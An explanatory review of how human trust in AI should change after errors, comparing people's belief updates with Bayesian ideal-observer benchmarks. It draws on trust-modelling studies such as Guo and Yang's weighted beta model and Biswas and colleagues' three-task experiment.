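# Ideal-observer benchmarks for judging how trust changes after AI errors

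## What it means to overreact or underreact to an AI error

People tend to trust an AI system less after they see it make a mistake. Judging whether they lose too much trust or too little requires a standard. One standard is the ideal observer, a computational model that receives the same evidence as a person and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which specifies how a probability should change given new evidence. A person overreacts when their belief changes more than the ideal observer's, and underreacts when it changes less. Psychologists also call underreaction conservatism.

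Suppose a user thinks an assistant is right 90% of the time, then lowers that estimate to 70% after one wrong answer. Whether this is an overreaction depends on the evidence behind the 90%. If it came from a published test in which the assistant answered 9,000 of 10,000 similar questions correctly, one error in ten was already expected, so a new error should barely change the estimate. In that case, the user has overreacted by almost the full 20 points.

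Now suppose that the provider runs two versions of the assistant and the user cannot tell which one they have. The better version is right 95% of the time and the worse one 45%, and nine users in ten get the better one. Before any answer arrives, the user should expect 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, the same starting figure as before. An error now carries real information, because the worse version makes eleven times as many of them. Bayes' rule in its odds form gives the size of the change:

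posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, here 9 to 1 in favour of the better version. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The better version errs 5% of the time and the worse one 55%, so the ratio for an error is 1/11. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 9 to 11, or a 45% chance that the user has the better version. The expected reliability falls to 0.45 × 95% + 0.55 × 45% = 67.5%. By this calculation, the user who says 70% has slightly underreacted.

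A correct answer would have moved the odds to 19 to 1 and the estimate to 92.5%. An error therefore lowers the estimate by 22.5 points, while a correct answer raises it by 2.5. This asymmetry follows from the arithmetic, because the user expects nine correct answers for every error, and nine rises of 2.5 points balance one fall of 22.5. In an experiment, it could easily be mistaken for prejudice against machines or excessive sensitivity to bad news.

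In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) report a general theorem by the economists Shmaya and Yariv on when a set of beliefs is compatible with Bayes' rule. Roughly, it is enough that the prior lies strictly between the beliefs that the possible observations would produce. A fall from 90% to 70% after an error is therefore compatible with Bayes' rule if a success would have pushed the user above 90%. (If the user really gives an error a 10% chance and the system does not change, a success should raise the estimate to about 92.2%.) This is why theorists fix the starting belief and the evidence before they call a response an overreaction. In *The Perils of Overreaction*, von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) define an agent as overreacting if the Bayesian posterior lies between the agent's prior and the agent's own posterior.

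### Belief, reported trust and reliance

The 90% and the 70% are beliefs about reliability, the probability that the AI's next answer is correct. Studies of trust often record something else. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) collected several measures in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants worked through three tasks of ten trials each with a simulated assistant. After every trial, participants stated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to answer the next one correctly. They also rated their agreement with "I trust the system" on a five-point scale. On every trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them.

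Researchers can use Bayes' rule to directly judge only stated probabilities. If someone's trust rating drops from 4 to 3, there is no ideal-observer rating to compare it with, because the scale doesn't define what probability a 4 represents. A researcher could estimate a conversion from ratings to probabilities, but any finding of overreaction or underreaction would then also depend on that conversion. Reported trust may also include things other than expected accuracy, such as a liking for the system.

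Reliance, meaning what a person does with the AI's output, is a decision that depends on the alternatives, so the same change in belief can justify a change in one person's behaviour but not in another's. Suppose two people lower their estimates of an assistant's accuracy from 90% to 70%, and all errors are equally bad. The person who would get 60% of the questions right alone should keep using the assistant, while the person who would get 80% right alone should stop.

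Researchers draw these distinctions more reliably when they define trust and reliance than when they measure them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as a subjective perception and reliance as observable behaviour. But *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers measure well-calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the AI's predictions. One definition in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) even equates appropriate trust with the share of tasks on which people followed the model when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong, which measures final accuracy rather than what people believed.

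### Accurate, justified, or harsher than toward a human

Even with a clean measure of belief, people who ask whether a reaction was excessive may be asking different things.

One way to judge a person's belief about an AI system's reliability is to check whether it matches the system's true reliability. Much work on trust in automation uses this standard, which Lee and See called calibration. As *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) summarises their account, trust should correspond to the system's trustworthiness, and a mismatch leads people to misuse or neglect the system.

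They may instead want to know whether the evidence the person has seen so far justifies the belief. Only this question calls for an ideal observer. Irlenbusch (2026) comes close to it in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, when he defines under-reliance as rejecting useful AI despite credible evidence that it performs well.

A justified belief can be badly wrong after a few observations. If a thousand users all have the better of the two versions, about fifty will see an error on the first answer. Each of those fifty should lower their confidence in the assistant to 67.5%, although it is right 95% of the time. A study that compares beliefs with the truth would classify them as distrusting a good system. A user who ignored the error and stayed at 90% would score better, despite disregarding informative evidence, and the same habit would mislead users of the worse version.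 The gap closes with more answers. Three correct answers in a row bring the ideal observer back to about 89%, and five to about 94%.

The remaining question is whether people treat an AI's error differently from the same error by a human. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) made this comparison famous, and one of its experiments shows how much the standards can differ. About a thousand participants predicted how US states rank by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions with roughly half the error. Some participants first watched the model make ten forecasts, some made ten themselves and saw the results, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether the model's forecast or their own would determine a bonus.

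Participants with no experience expected the model to get 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had watched only the model expected 15.2. The true figure was 6.0, so seeing the model err made beliefs about it considerably more accurate, though still much too optimistic. Participants' reactions look less reasonable when compared with how they treated their own errors. Confidence in the model fell from 3.75 to 3.34 on a five-point scale, while people who saw their own, larger errors lost almost no confidence in themselves (2.92 to 2.78, not a statistically significant difference). This contrast depends on the measure, however, because the number of states participants expected to get exactly right themselves also fell by half, from 16.7 to 8.4, after they saw their own results.

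Dietvorst and colleagues did not compute a Bayesian benchmark for how much faith participants should have lost in the model, and their published averages are not enough to calculate one. A model that is exactly right 12% of the time will show about one perfect forecast in ten. Participants' average expectation fell from 61% to 30%, roughly three-fifths of the way to the true rate, so they still overestimated the model. That drop could be too small or too large, depending on how firmly people held the initial 61%, which the study did not measure. Biswas and colleagues describe algorithm aversion, the avoidance of algorithms after seeing them err, as a drop in trust beyond what Bayesian updating would suggest, but this experiment cannot establish that the drop was excessive. It does show that participants made a choice that cost them money. Those who had seen the model perform bet on it less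 often, although its forecasts would have earned an average of 49 cents, compared with 30 cents for their own.

### Overreliance without an optimum

The words "overreliance" and "underreliance" imply a right amount of reliance, but often nobody has worked out what that amount is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) observe that computing researchers use the terms for excessive or deficient trust without measuring it against an optimal benchmark of usage. A common definition of overreliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) repeats, is adopting an output that is wrong. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice counts as under-reliance. Ten of their 22 studies score reliance this way.

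The traditional score is based on hindsight, because it depends on whether the assistant's answer turned out to be right. If someone is right 60% of the time alone, works with an assistant that is right 90% of the time, and can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, their best policy is to accept every answer. The traditional score would still record over-reliance on one answer in ten.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out a contradiction. Human-AI teams often do better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow the AI too seldom. Yet when researchers apply the usual definition to the same data, they attribute most of the loss to people accepting wrong recommendations, which counts as following the AI too often. Guo and colleagues propose comparing people with a rational decision-maker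 who has the same information. They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own judgment, and call it over-reliance only when that probability exceeds the rational decision-maker's.

Their proposal supplies the missing optimum for a rational decision-maker who already knows the statistical process that generates the AI's and the human's answers. A user who has just seen the AI make a mistake is still learning how reliable it is, so a benchmark for that user needs further assumptions.

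### What every benchmark has to assume

An ideal observer needs a prior, which consists of the belief held before the evidence and the strength of that belief, which can be counted in imagined past observations. If the researcher picks the wrong prior, a flawless learner will look biased. Suppose a study of the two-version assistant assumes that everyone starts out 90% sure of having the better version, but one participant is only 85% sure. After an error, this participant should say 62%, but the study's benchmark is 67.5%, so the researcher records an overreaction. After a success, the participant should say 91.1%, but the benchmark is 92.5%, so the participant appears to underreact. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer note that with two hypotheses and two possible observations, a misspecified prior always produces apparent overreaction to one of the observations, and apparent underreaction to the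 other if the prior is not too far off.

The ideal estimate also depends on the likelihood, which is how probable the error is under each hypothesis about the system. The ratio of 1/11 treated all questions alike. If the assistant got a question wrong that both versions miss equally often, the ratio is 1, the ideal estimate for ordinary questions stays at 90%, and the user who dropped to 70% overreacted after all. An error that the better version almost never makes would justify a fall below 67.5%.

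Stability is the assumption about whether the AI's reliability stays the same over time. The user with the record of 10,000 test questions had good reason to disregard one error if the provider had not replaced the model since the test. If the provider had replaced it, the record is from a different system and the error deserves far more weight. A researcher who assumes the system is fixed will conclude that a user who reasonably suspects a change is overreacting.

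A benchmark must also specify what the person learns about whether the answer was right. Suppose the user checks the assistant against a source that is reliable half the time and otherwise no better than a coin toss. The better version then gets a "wrong" mark 27.5% of the time and the worse one 52.5%, and the ideal estimate falls only from 90% to about 86%. This calculation has the same form as Noor and Yang's model of a person who does not fully trust the accuracy of the information they receive. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) shows that a perfectly Bayesian person who takes in only part of a signal can appear to overreact or underreact when an analyst compares them with someone who has all of it. To avoid these problems, Biswas and colleagues scripted the AI's accuracy at a fixed 30%, 60% or 90% for each task and showed participants the correct answer after every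 trial, so that each outcome had a well-defined likelihood.

A study that compares only stated probabilities can ignore the time that checks and errors take, because Bayes' rule does not include it. A study of behaviour must take it into account. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches every error. If an unnoticed error wastes five minutes, accepting an answer unchecked wastes an average of half a minute at 90% reliability and a minute and a half at 70%, so the user should accept answers unchecked at 90% and check them at 70%. If an unnoticed error wastes only three minutes, the average loss at 70% is still under a minute, so a user who continues to accept answers unchecked after an error may have taken full account of it.

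## How far one error should lower an estimate of fixed reliability

The assistant with two versions could have only two reliabilities, 95% or 45%. Users can seldom narrow the possibilities that far. An unfamiliar assistant might be right 97%, 88% or 60% of the time. The simplest ideal observer assumes that the reliability is a fixed number, that each answer has the same chance of being right whatever happened before, and that the user always learns whether it was right. The only evidence that matters is then the number of successes and the number of errors, so this observer is called the counting observer, or in statistics the beta-binomial model.

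### From counts to an estimate

Let θ stand for the unknown reliability. The observer's prior spreads belief over every value of θ from 0 to 1. For convenience it takes the form of a Beta distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, a and b (the sign ∝ means "proportional to"):

density of θ ∝ θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1)

A success has probability θ and an error has probability 1 − θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of whatever happened, so after s successes and f errors the curve becomes

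density of θ ∝ θ^(a + s − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b + f − 1)

The updated curve is also a Beta curve, with parameters a + s and b + f, so a and b work like counts of successes and errors from before the record began. Biswas and colleagues, who use this observer as the benchmark for their simulated assistant, describe a and b as pseudocounts of imagined past outcomes. For a Beta curve with parameters a and b, the probability that the next answer is correct is the curve's mean, a/(a + b).

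It is easier to think in terms of the mean, m = a/(a + b), and the prior strength, n = a + b. One observation then changes the estimate as follows:

after an error, m falls by m/(n + 1)

after a success, m rises by (1 − m)/(n + 1)

Someone who starts at 90% with a prior strength of 10 has, in effect, counted nine successes and one error. (A person would reach this state by treating every reliability as equally likely and then seeing eight correct answers in a row.) An error lowers the estimate to 81.8% (nine out of eleven), while a success raises it to 90.9% (ten out of eleven). After an error, it takes nine successes to bring the estimate back to 90% (18 out of 20).

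With the same starting estimate of 90%, prior strength decides how much one outcome matters:

| Prior strength (n) | Estimate after an error | Estimate after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 95% |
| 10 | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 89.1% | 90.1% |

The estimate falls as far as 45% because the observer's prior belief is unusual. With a prior strength of 1, the observer sees a 62% chance that the system is right more than 99% of the time, and spreads the remaining belief over all lower reliabilities. A single error all but rules out near-perfect reliability and leaves belief spread almost evenly across the whole range. By contrast, the user whose 90% estimate came from 10,000 test questions has a prior strength of 10,000, and should lower the estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point after one error.

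The user whose estimate dropped from 90% to 70% behaved like a counting observer with a prior strength of 3.5. A study has to measure separately whether the user's belief was really that weak.

The same calculation can run one trial at a time:

new estimate = old estimate + (outcome − old estimate)/(n + t)

Here the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for an error, and t numbers the trials from 1. The learning rate, 1/(n + t), shrinks with each trial, so later errors move the estimate less. With a prior strength of n = 10, an error lowers an estimate of 90% by 8.2 points on the first trial but by only 0.9 points on the 91st.

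The order of the outcomes does not affect the final estimate. One error followed by nine successes leads to 90%, and so do nine successes followed by one error, although the error lowers the estimate by 8.2 points when it comes first and by 4.7 when it comes last. A user who gives recent outcomes extra weight updates differently from this observer, perhaps with good reason if the system could have changed.

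### Why an error should cost more than a success earns

The counting observer has the same learning rate after an error as after a success, so its estimate changes more when the outcome is further from the estimate. At an estimate of 90%, an error is 90 points below the estimate and a success is only 10 points above it, so an error lowers the estimate nine times as much as a success raises it. The two-version assistant gave the same ratio. For any estimate m, the ratio is m/(1 − m) whatever the prior strength, so it is 4 at 80% and 1 at 50%.

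People are often observed to lose trust faster than they gain it. This observer therefore does the same with any system it expects to be right more than half the time, which on yes-or-no questions means any system it thinks is better than chance. When it expects a system to be right less than half the time, it gains trust faster than it loses it. For example, an observer who expects an assistant to be right 30% of the time should gain more than twice as much trust from a success as it loses from an error.

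Researchers have often treated the asymmetry as a fact about human psychology. According to *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004), Slovic found in 1993 that negative events concerning nuclear energy affected reported trust much more than positive ones did, and attributed this to an "asymmetry principle" that trust is easier to destroy than to create. Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey of 396 people in Britain found the same pattern for genetically modified food.

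Automation researchers call this pattern "negativity bias". In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured it over 40 trials with 75 participants. On each trial, participants tried to recognise which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a line from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", scored from 0 to 100. A wrong recommendation lowered the rating by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 points and a correct one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9, depending on how the participants' own answers turned out.

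In the two comparisons that held participants' own answers constant, Yang and colleagues found that errors moved the rating 2.6 and 3.1 times as far as successes, averaged over all three aids. The aids were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. A counting observer who had learned these figures would show ratios of 2.3, 4 and 9. The measured asymmetry is therefore about what an ideal observer would show with the least reliable aid, and smaller than with the other two.

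Even a badly biased rating would show a similar ratio once it settled, so this ratio does not show that the participants learned well. If a rating hovers around some level, its rises and falls must cancel out. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, there are nine rises for every fall, so the average fall must be nine times the average rise, even if the rating hovers far too low. The raw sizes of the steps therefore cannot show whether a rating is biased.

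Other results in the same experiment fit the counting observer less well. An observer who expects 70% reliability should raise their estimate three times as much after a success as one who expects 90% with equally strong beliefs, but Yang and colleagues found that the aid's reliability had no significant effect on the size of trust adjustments. Participants also lost more trust when they had abandoned a correct answer for the aid's wrong one (5.0 points) than when they had kept their correct answer (3.7). The counting observer would lower their estimate equally in both cases, because the aid was wrong in both.

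A better test for bias is to compare errors and successes that differ from the person's expectation by the same amount. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) come close to this in *The Belief Update Gate*, a reanalysis of their three-task experiment. After they controlled for the size of that difference, participants were somewhat less likely to change their stated belief when the AI had been right than when it had been wrong. This could reflect a special sensitivity to failure, but it could also arise because people with high estimates have little room to raise them, or because they ignore small changes when using the slider.

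The reanalysis also compared several models of how each participant's belief changed over a task's ten trials. A model with one constant learning rate for successes and another for errors was the best fit for 26.1% of these sequences, second only to a model in which the belief never changed. This is weak evidence because ten trials are too few to distinguish the models reliably. When Biswas and colleagues simulated data from the model with two learning rates, their main selection method identified it correctly only 40% of the time.

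### A model that weights errors and successes separately

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned the counting observer into a model for predicting people's trust ratings. They wanted it to reproduce three findings from earlier experiments: trust depends on its previous level, failures usually affect it more than successes, and it stabilises with experience. Their model keeps two running totals, α and β. A success adds a weight wˢ to α, and a failure adds a weight wᶠ to β. The predicted rating is

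trust = α/(α + β)

If the two weights are equal, this model is equivalent to the counting observer, because dividing everything by the common weight leaves the prediction unchanged. The counting observer's rating already falls more after a failure than it rises after a success whenever it is above one half. A larger failure weight adds a further asymmetry.

To illustrate the model, Guo and Yang set the success weight at 20 and the failure weight at 50. If α starts at 180 and β at 20, the rating begins at 90%. A success raises it to 90.9%, as it would for the counting observer with a prior strength of 10, but a failure lowers it to 72%, compared with 81.8% for the counting observer. The fall is about twenty times the rise, compared with nine times for an ideal observer.

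The fall to 72% alone would not reveal the unequal weights, because a counting observer with a prior strength of 4 would also lower its estimate from 90% to 72% after an error. But that observer would raise its estimate to 92% after a success, so comparing responses to a success can tell the two apart.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission. Participants steered four drones with a joystick while checking images for threats, and could see only one of the two displays at a time. A detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time told them whether a threat was present. To predict one person's ratings, the researchers first estimated typical parameter values from the other 38 participants. They then fitted the model to the person's ratings from the first ten trials and updated the fit with one further rating every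 ten trials.

Guo and Yang's predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.101 for Lee and Moray's 1992 time-series model and 0.139 for Optimo, Xu and Dudek's 2015 model. Guo and Yang had modified both comparison models to use only the record of successes and failures, so neither used all the information it was designed for. The accuracy of their own predictions also depended on how often they updated the model with a new rating. The error was 0.059 with a rating every two trials and 0.085 with one every 25.

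One likely reason for the better fit is that each new outcome matters less as the totals grow. Guo and Yang note that most participants' ratings moved around at first and then settled, which the rival models' linear updates could not capture. People resembled the counting observer in this way, but differed from it in that their fitted failure weights generally exceeded their success weights.

Unequal weights have a cost that experience cannot remove. If the true reliability is r, the rating eventually settles at

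r wˢ/(r wˢ + (1 − r) wᶠ)

With a reliability of 0.9 and weights of 20 and 50, this is 18/(18 + 5), or 0.78. The counting observer would settle at 0.9 from any prior that did not rule that value out, but the observer with unequal weights would remain 12 points too low even after a million trials. For a system that is right 70% of the time, the observer with unequal weights would settle at 48%, and so judge a useful system to be slightly worse than a coin toss.

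These weights are a mistake only if every outcome is equally informative, as the counting observer assumes. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports a case where that assumption fails. People working with an overconfident AI had a learning rate for their baseline trust of 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers. The paper attributes this difference to a confident mistake being the strongest evidence that such an AI overstates its confidence.

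### Whether "Bayesian decision makers" are Bayesian

Guo and Yang used an automatic clustering method to sort their participants into three types, based on the model's prediction error for each person and the average logarithm of that person's trust ratings. The model predicted the ratings of "Bayesian decision makers" well, the ratings of "oscillators" swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout.

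Neither number measures distance from an ideal observer. The model has four adjustable parameters for each person, including the two weights, so it can closely fit someone who counts each failure two and a half times as heavily as a success. That person could be labeled "Bayesian" despite permanently underrating a reliable system. Someone who left the slider at 65% for all 100 trials could also get that label, because the model can fit a flat line by using a very strong prior.

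The "Bayesian inference" in Guo and Yang's title refers to how they estimate each person's parameters, a method that would work equally well on people who did not follow Bayes' rule. Their Beta curve describes how a person's ratings scatter around the predicted value, whereas the counting observer's describes uncertainty about the system's reliability.

A larger experiment suggests that many people in the "Bayesian" group do weight outcomes about equally. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, fitted the same model to 130 people working with a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. They classified 91 participants as Bayesian decision makers, 25 as disbelievers and 14 as oscillators. The Bayesian group's average weights were 2.21 for successes and 1.88 for failures, while the disbelievers' were 0.43 for successes and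 6.48 for failures. Across all participants, failures had a higher average weight than successes (2.57 against 1.64), but only because of the 25 disbelievers. Among the other 105, successes had the higher average weight (about 1.92 against 1.64).

Equal weights bring this group closer to the ideal observer, but their priors seem too strong. Their initial totals averaged 232 for α and 128 for β. With weights of about 2, the prior is equivalent to roughly 175 trials, more than the whole experiment contained, and one failure at the start would lower the predicted rating by only a third of a point. (These are averages of fitted values, so the calculation is rough.) Participants had seen the detector in only eight practice trials, and the researchers had told them that its reliability would be different in the experiment. It is hard to see what evidence could have justified such a firm prior,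 though the label "Bayesian" does not require any.

### Whether a trust rating is a probability

All these fits treat a trust rating as a probability, which is badly wrong for the disbelievers. Their typical rating in Chung and Yang's experiment was about 0.12 (a geometric mean). As a probability, this would mean they expected the detector to be wrong nearly nine times out of ten. Since the detector could only report "danger" or "clear", they should then have done the opposite of what it recommended and expected to be right 88% of the time. Instead, they checked the images themselves on 78% of trials and followed the detector without checking on another 18%. They evidently considered it unreliable, but they can't have thought it was almost always wrong.

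Converting verbal ratings into percentages does not solve the problem. In *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024) used a seven-point trust scale and set "neutral" at 50%. They obtained a failure weight of 4.54 and a success weight of 3.79, which they took to agree with earlier findings that failures matter more. These weights come from a single participant and depend on the conversion. Someone can feel neutral about a robot without expecting it to fail half the time, and Dagdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the distances between points on such a scale may vary from person to person.

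The choice of scale can even produce the unequal weights. Take a perfect counting observer, whose odds that the next answer is correct are (a + s) to (b + f) after s successes and f errors. Suppose this observer uses the word "trust" sparingly and always gives a rating whose odds are 0.4 times those of its actual belief. A belief of 90% then appears as a rating of 78%. The odds of the rating are (0.4a + 0.4s) to (b + f), which is exactly Guo and Yang's model with a success weight of 0.4 and a failure weight of 1, the same ratio as 20 to 50. Trust ratings alone are therefore not enough to distinguish this unbiased learner from someone who gives failures too much weight.

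The ratings in Yang and colleagues' picture experiment allow either interpretation. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. If participants meant these ratings as probabilities, they underestimated all three aids. If they were marking their trust on a scale, they may have known quite well how often each aid was right but not considered 90% accuracy worth 90 points.

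Asking about trust and reliability separately would help settle the matter. In the drone experiment, participants rated both their trust in the drones and how reliable the drones seemed after every trial, but Guo and Yang fitted their model only to the trust ratings. If the same model showed no extra weight on failures when fitted to the reliability ratings, the way people use the trust scale would be the likelier explanation.

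## Measuring belief changes against each person's own prior

A trust rating doesn't show what probability a person has in mind or how firmly they hold it. Biswas and colleagues asked about both in their three-task experiment. Participants stated the probability that the AI would be right, and before each task they answered questions that revealed how strong this belief was. The researchers could then compute a separate counting observer for each participant and compare the participant's beliefs with the observer's trial by trial. Participants' beliefs moved about half as far as the observers' did, which the researchers interpreted as underreaction.

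### The three tasks

The researchers recruited 240 American adults online. Participants checked sentences for grammatical errors, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures, completing 7,200 trials in total. The simulated AI was right on three of the ten grammar trials, six of the ten travel trials and nine of the ten picture trials. The order of the tasks and the positions of the AI's errors were random. Participants saw all the AI's successes and errors even if they never let it answer for them, so everyone had a complete record to learn from.

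### Finding the strength of a belief

Before the first trial of a task, participants gave their opening belief and answered two hypothetical questions. If the AI's next answer were correct, what would they believe about the one after it? And if it were incorrect? Researchers call this counterfactual elicitation. For a counting observer with prior strength n, the two answers differ by an amount that depends only on n:

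belief after a success − belief after an error = 1/(n + 1)

Suppose someone starts at 80% and says that an error would lower this to 64% and a success would raise it to 84%. The gap between those two answers is 20 points, or 1/5, so n is 4. After a first error, the ideal observer's estimate drops by 16 points. A second error would lower it from 64% to 53.3%, a smaller drop of 10.7 points, because the learning rate has shrunk from 1/5 to 1/6.

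People give three numbers, from which the method calculates two unknowns, so their answers can contradict each other. Imagine that the same person forecasts 70% after an error and 90% after a success. The gap is still 20 points, which again gives a prior strength of 4. But the 10-point drop alone implies a strength of 7, and the 10-point rise alone implies 1. No Bayesian could give these answers, because the two possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one. Here they average 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%, not 80%. People who expect to move equally far in both directions may not notice the contradiction.

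Biswas and colleagues used three rules to handle unusable answers, such as a forecast that an error would raise the belief. A strict rule kept 3,430 of the 7,200 belief changes, and a lenient rule kept 5,670. A hybrid rule kept 6,560 by using the elicited strength where possible and assuming a fixed value for most of the rest.

### A slope of one half

The researchers then regressed observed changes on ideal ones. For each participant and task, they first subtracted the average change from both, so that a general drift up or down would not count as learning. A slope of 1 means that beliefs respond to outcomes as much as the ideal observer's do, while a slope below 1 indicates underreaction and a slope above 1 overreaction.

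The slope was 0.52 under the strict rule, with a standard error of 0.06, and 0.47 to 0.49 under the others. If the slope were the same for errors and successes, the belief of the person in the example would drop by about 8 points after a first error instead of 16. The result hardly changed when the hybrid rule used a prior strength of 5, 10 or 20 where there was no usable answer.

On the first trial, this slope measures whether people follow their own forecasts, because the ideal change is the change they predicted. On later trials, it also tests whether their learning rate shrinks as the counting observer's does. It does not test whether their prior was reasonable. Someone who starts at 80% on a hunch, forecasts a drop to 75% after an error and then drops to 75% counts as an ideal learner with a prior strength of 15, even though a hunch is much weaker evidence than 15 observations.

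### Noise in the elicited priors

People answer hypothetical questions imprecisely, and this can make perfect learners appear to underreact. Take two people whose true prior strength is 4, so that their beliefs after a success and after an error really differ by 20 points. One carelessly forecasts a gap of 30 points and the other a gap of 10. Measured against these forecasts, their slopes on the first trial are 20/30 = 0.67 and 20/10 = 2. A pooled regression gives more weight to the person with the larger ideal changes, so the combined slope is

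(30 × 20 + 10 × 20)/(30² + 10²) = 0.8

Both people learned perfectly and their forecasts were right on average, yet they appear to underreact by a fifth. This happens because random error in a regression's explanatory variable pulls the slope towards zero, an effect statisticians call attenuation.

Attenuation probably explains only part of the result. To reduce a true slope of 1 to 0.52 on the first trial, the errors in the forecast gaps would have to be about as large as the gaps. These errors also matter less as evidence accumulates. By the tenth trial, the two careless people's computed learning rates are 8.1% and 5.3%, against a true rate of 7.1%, and their pooled slope for that trial is almost exactly 1. If noise were the main cause, people with the most orderly answers should also show a clearly higher slope. The strict rule did give the highest slope, but only by 0.03 to 0.05, which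 is within the margin of error.

Some noise works in the opposite direction. If a person who believes 80% accidentally enters 85% and then correctly reports 64% after an error, the recorded drop grows from 16 points to 21, while the ideal drop grows only from 16 to 17. Asking the hypothetical questions twice would show how noisy the answers are and let researchers correct the slope.

### Whether people can forecast their own learning

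The benchmark also assumes that people know how they would react to evidence they haven't seen. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, tested this assumption with a standard laboratory task. A computer picked one of two bags, each with a known mix of blue and orange balls, and drew a ball from it. Some participants saw the ball's colour and then judged which bag it came from. Others said in advance what they would believe after seeing each colour, which is the format of the two questions about the AI.

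Beliefs stated in advance were about a third further from the Bayesian answer, and people underreacted more to imagined balls than to real ones. The two formats gave similar results when both colours were equally informative, but differed when one colour was more informative, because people tended to treat the colours as equally informative. An AI's successes and errors are usually not equally informative. In the example above, an error is worth 16 points and a success only 4.

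If participants in the AI experiment also forecast changes that were too small, the researchers overestimated the strength of the participants' priors and set the ideal changes too small. The measured slope would then be too high, and participants would have underreacted even more than it suggests. This bias therefore cannot explain the slope of one half.

In the AI experiment, people reacted less to real outcomes than they had forecast, the reverse of what Aina and colleagues found. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed their data and found that only 37% of reports changed after the first trial of a task. Under their hybrid rule, 440 of the 720 sets of forecasts were usable. Even if every report that changed came from this group, about 40% of the group forecast a change and then immediately reported none. The hypothetical questions may have prompted people to forecast a change that they didn't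 feel, or didn't bother to report, when a real outcome arrived.

### Reports that never move

Across all trials, 67.3% of reports were identical to the previous one, whereas the counting observers would have left only about 5% unchanged. Biswas and colleagues therefore asked how much of the apparent underreaction came from unchanged reports. The slope was 0.49 across all reports in this analysis. It rose to 0.68 when they excluded the sequences that a no-change model described best, and to 0.95 when they included only the reports that changed.

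The figure of 0.95 comes only from reports that changed, and selecting those reports also selects larger changes. Someone who keeps their estimate unchanged after four successes in a row and then raises it by the total for all five will appear to overreact greatly to the fifth. The figure therefore does not show that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention, and Biswas and colleagues treat it as a description of the data rather than an estimate of how people learn.

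Delayed reporting also distorts the overall slope, by lowering it. Suppose a perfect learner touches the slider only on every second trial, each time entering their up-to-date belief. Half of the ideal changes then show up in the reports one trial late. If successes and errors come in random order, this person's slope will be about 0.5, although every report they enter is correct. Someone who always moves the slider half as far as they should would have about the same slope, so the published slope alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

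The timing of reports during a task doesn't matter when only the beliefs at its start and end are compared. Participants who changed at least one report during the experiment started each task an average of 30.5 points from the AI's true accuracy and finished 21.1 points away. The AI's record over ten trials matched its scripted accuracy exactly, so a counting observer with a prior strength of n would finish at n/(n + 10) of its starting distance. A prior strength of 10 would have halved the distance to about 15 points. These participants finished about as far away as an observer with a prior strength of 22 would have.

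The comparison is rough because careless slider settings also add to the final distance, but it suggests that delayed reporting is not the whole explanation. Participants who never changed a report stayed 29.5 points off, even though the outcomes they saw were, on average, as surprising as those the others saw. It is unclear from the reports whether these people failed to learn or learned but did not report it.

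### What the slope leaves out about errors

People are supposed to overreact to an AI's errors in particular, and a single slope for all outcomes does not test this directly. Within a task, the ideal changes fall into two groups, rises after successes and drops after errors. The slope mainly compares the distance between people's average responses to the two outcomes with the distance between the ideal responses. Three people who start at 80% with a prior strength of 4 could all have a slope of 0.5 on the first trial:

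| | Change after a success | Change after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | +4 | −16 |
| Moves half as far each time | +2 | −8 |
| Responds only to errors | 0 | −10 |
| Responds only to successes | +10 | 0 |

The person who responds only to successes greatly overreacts to them and ignores errors entirely, yet would be classed as underreacting overall.

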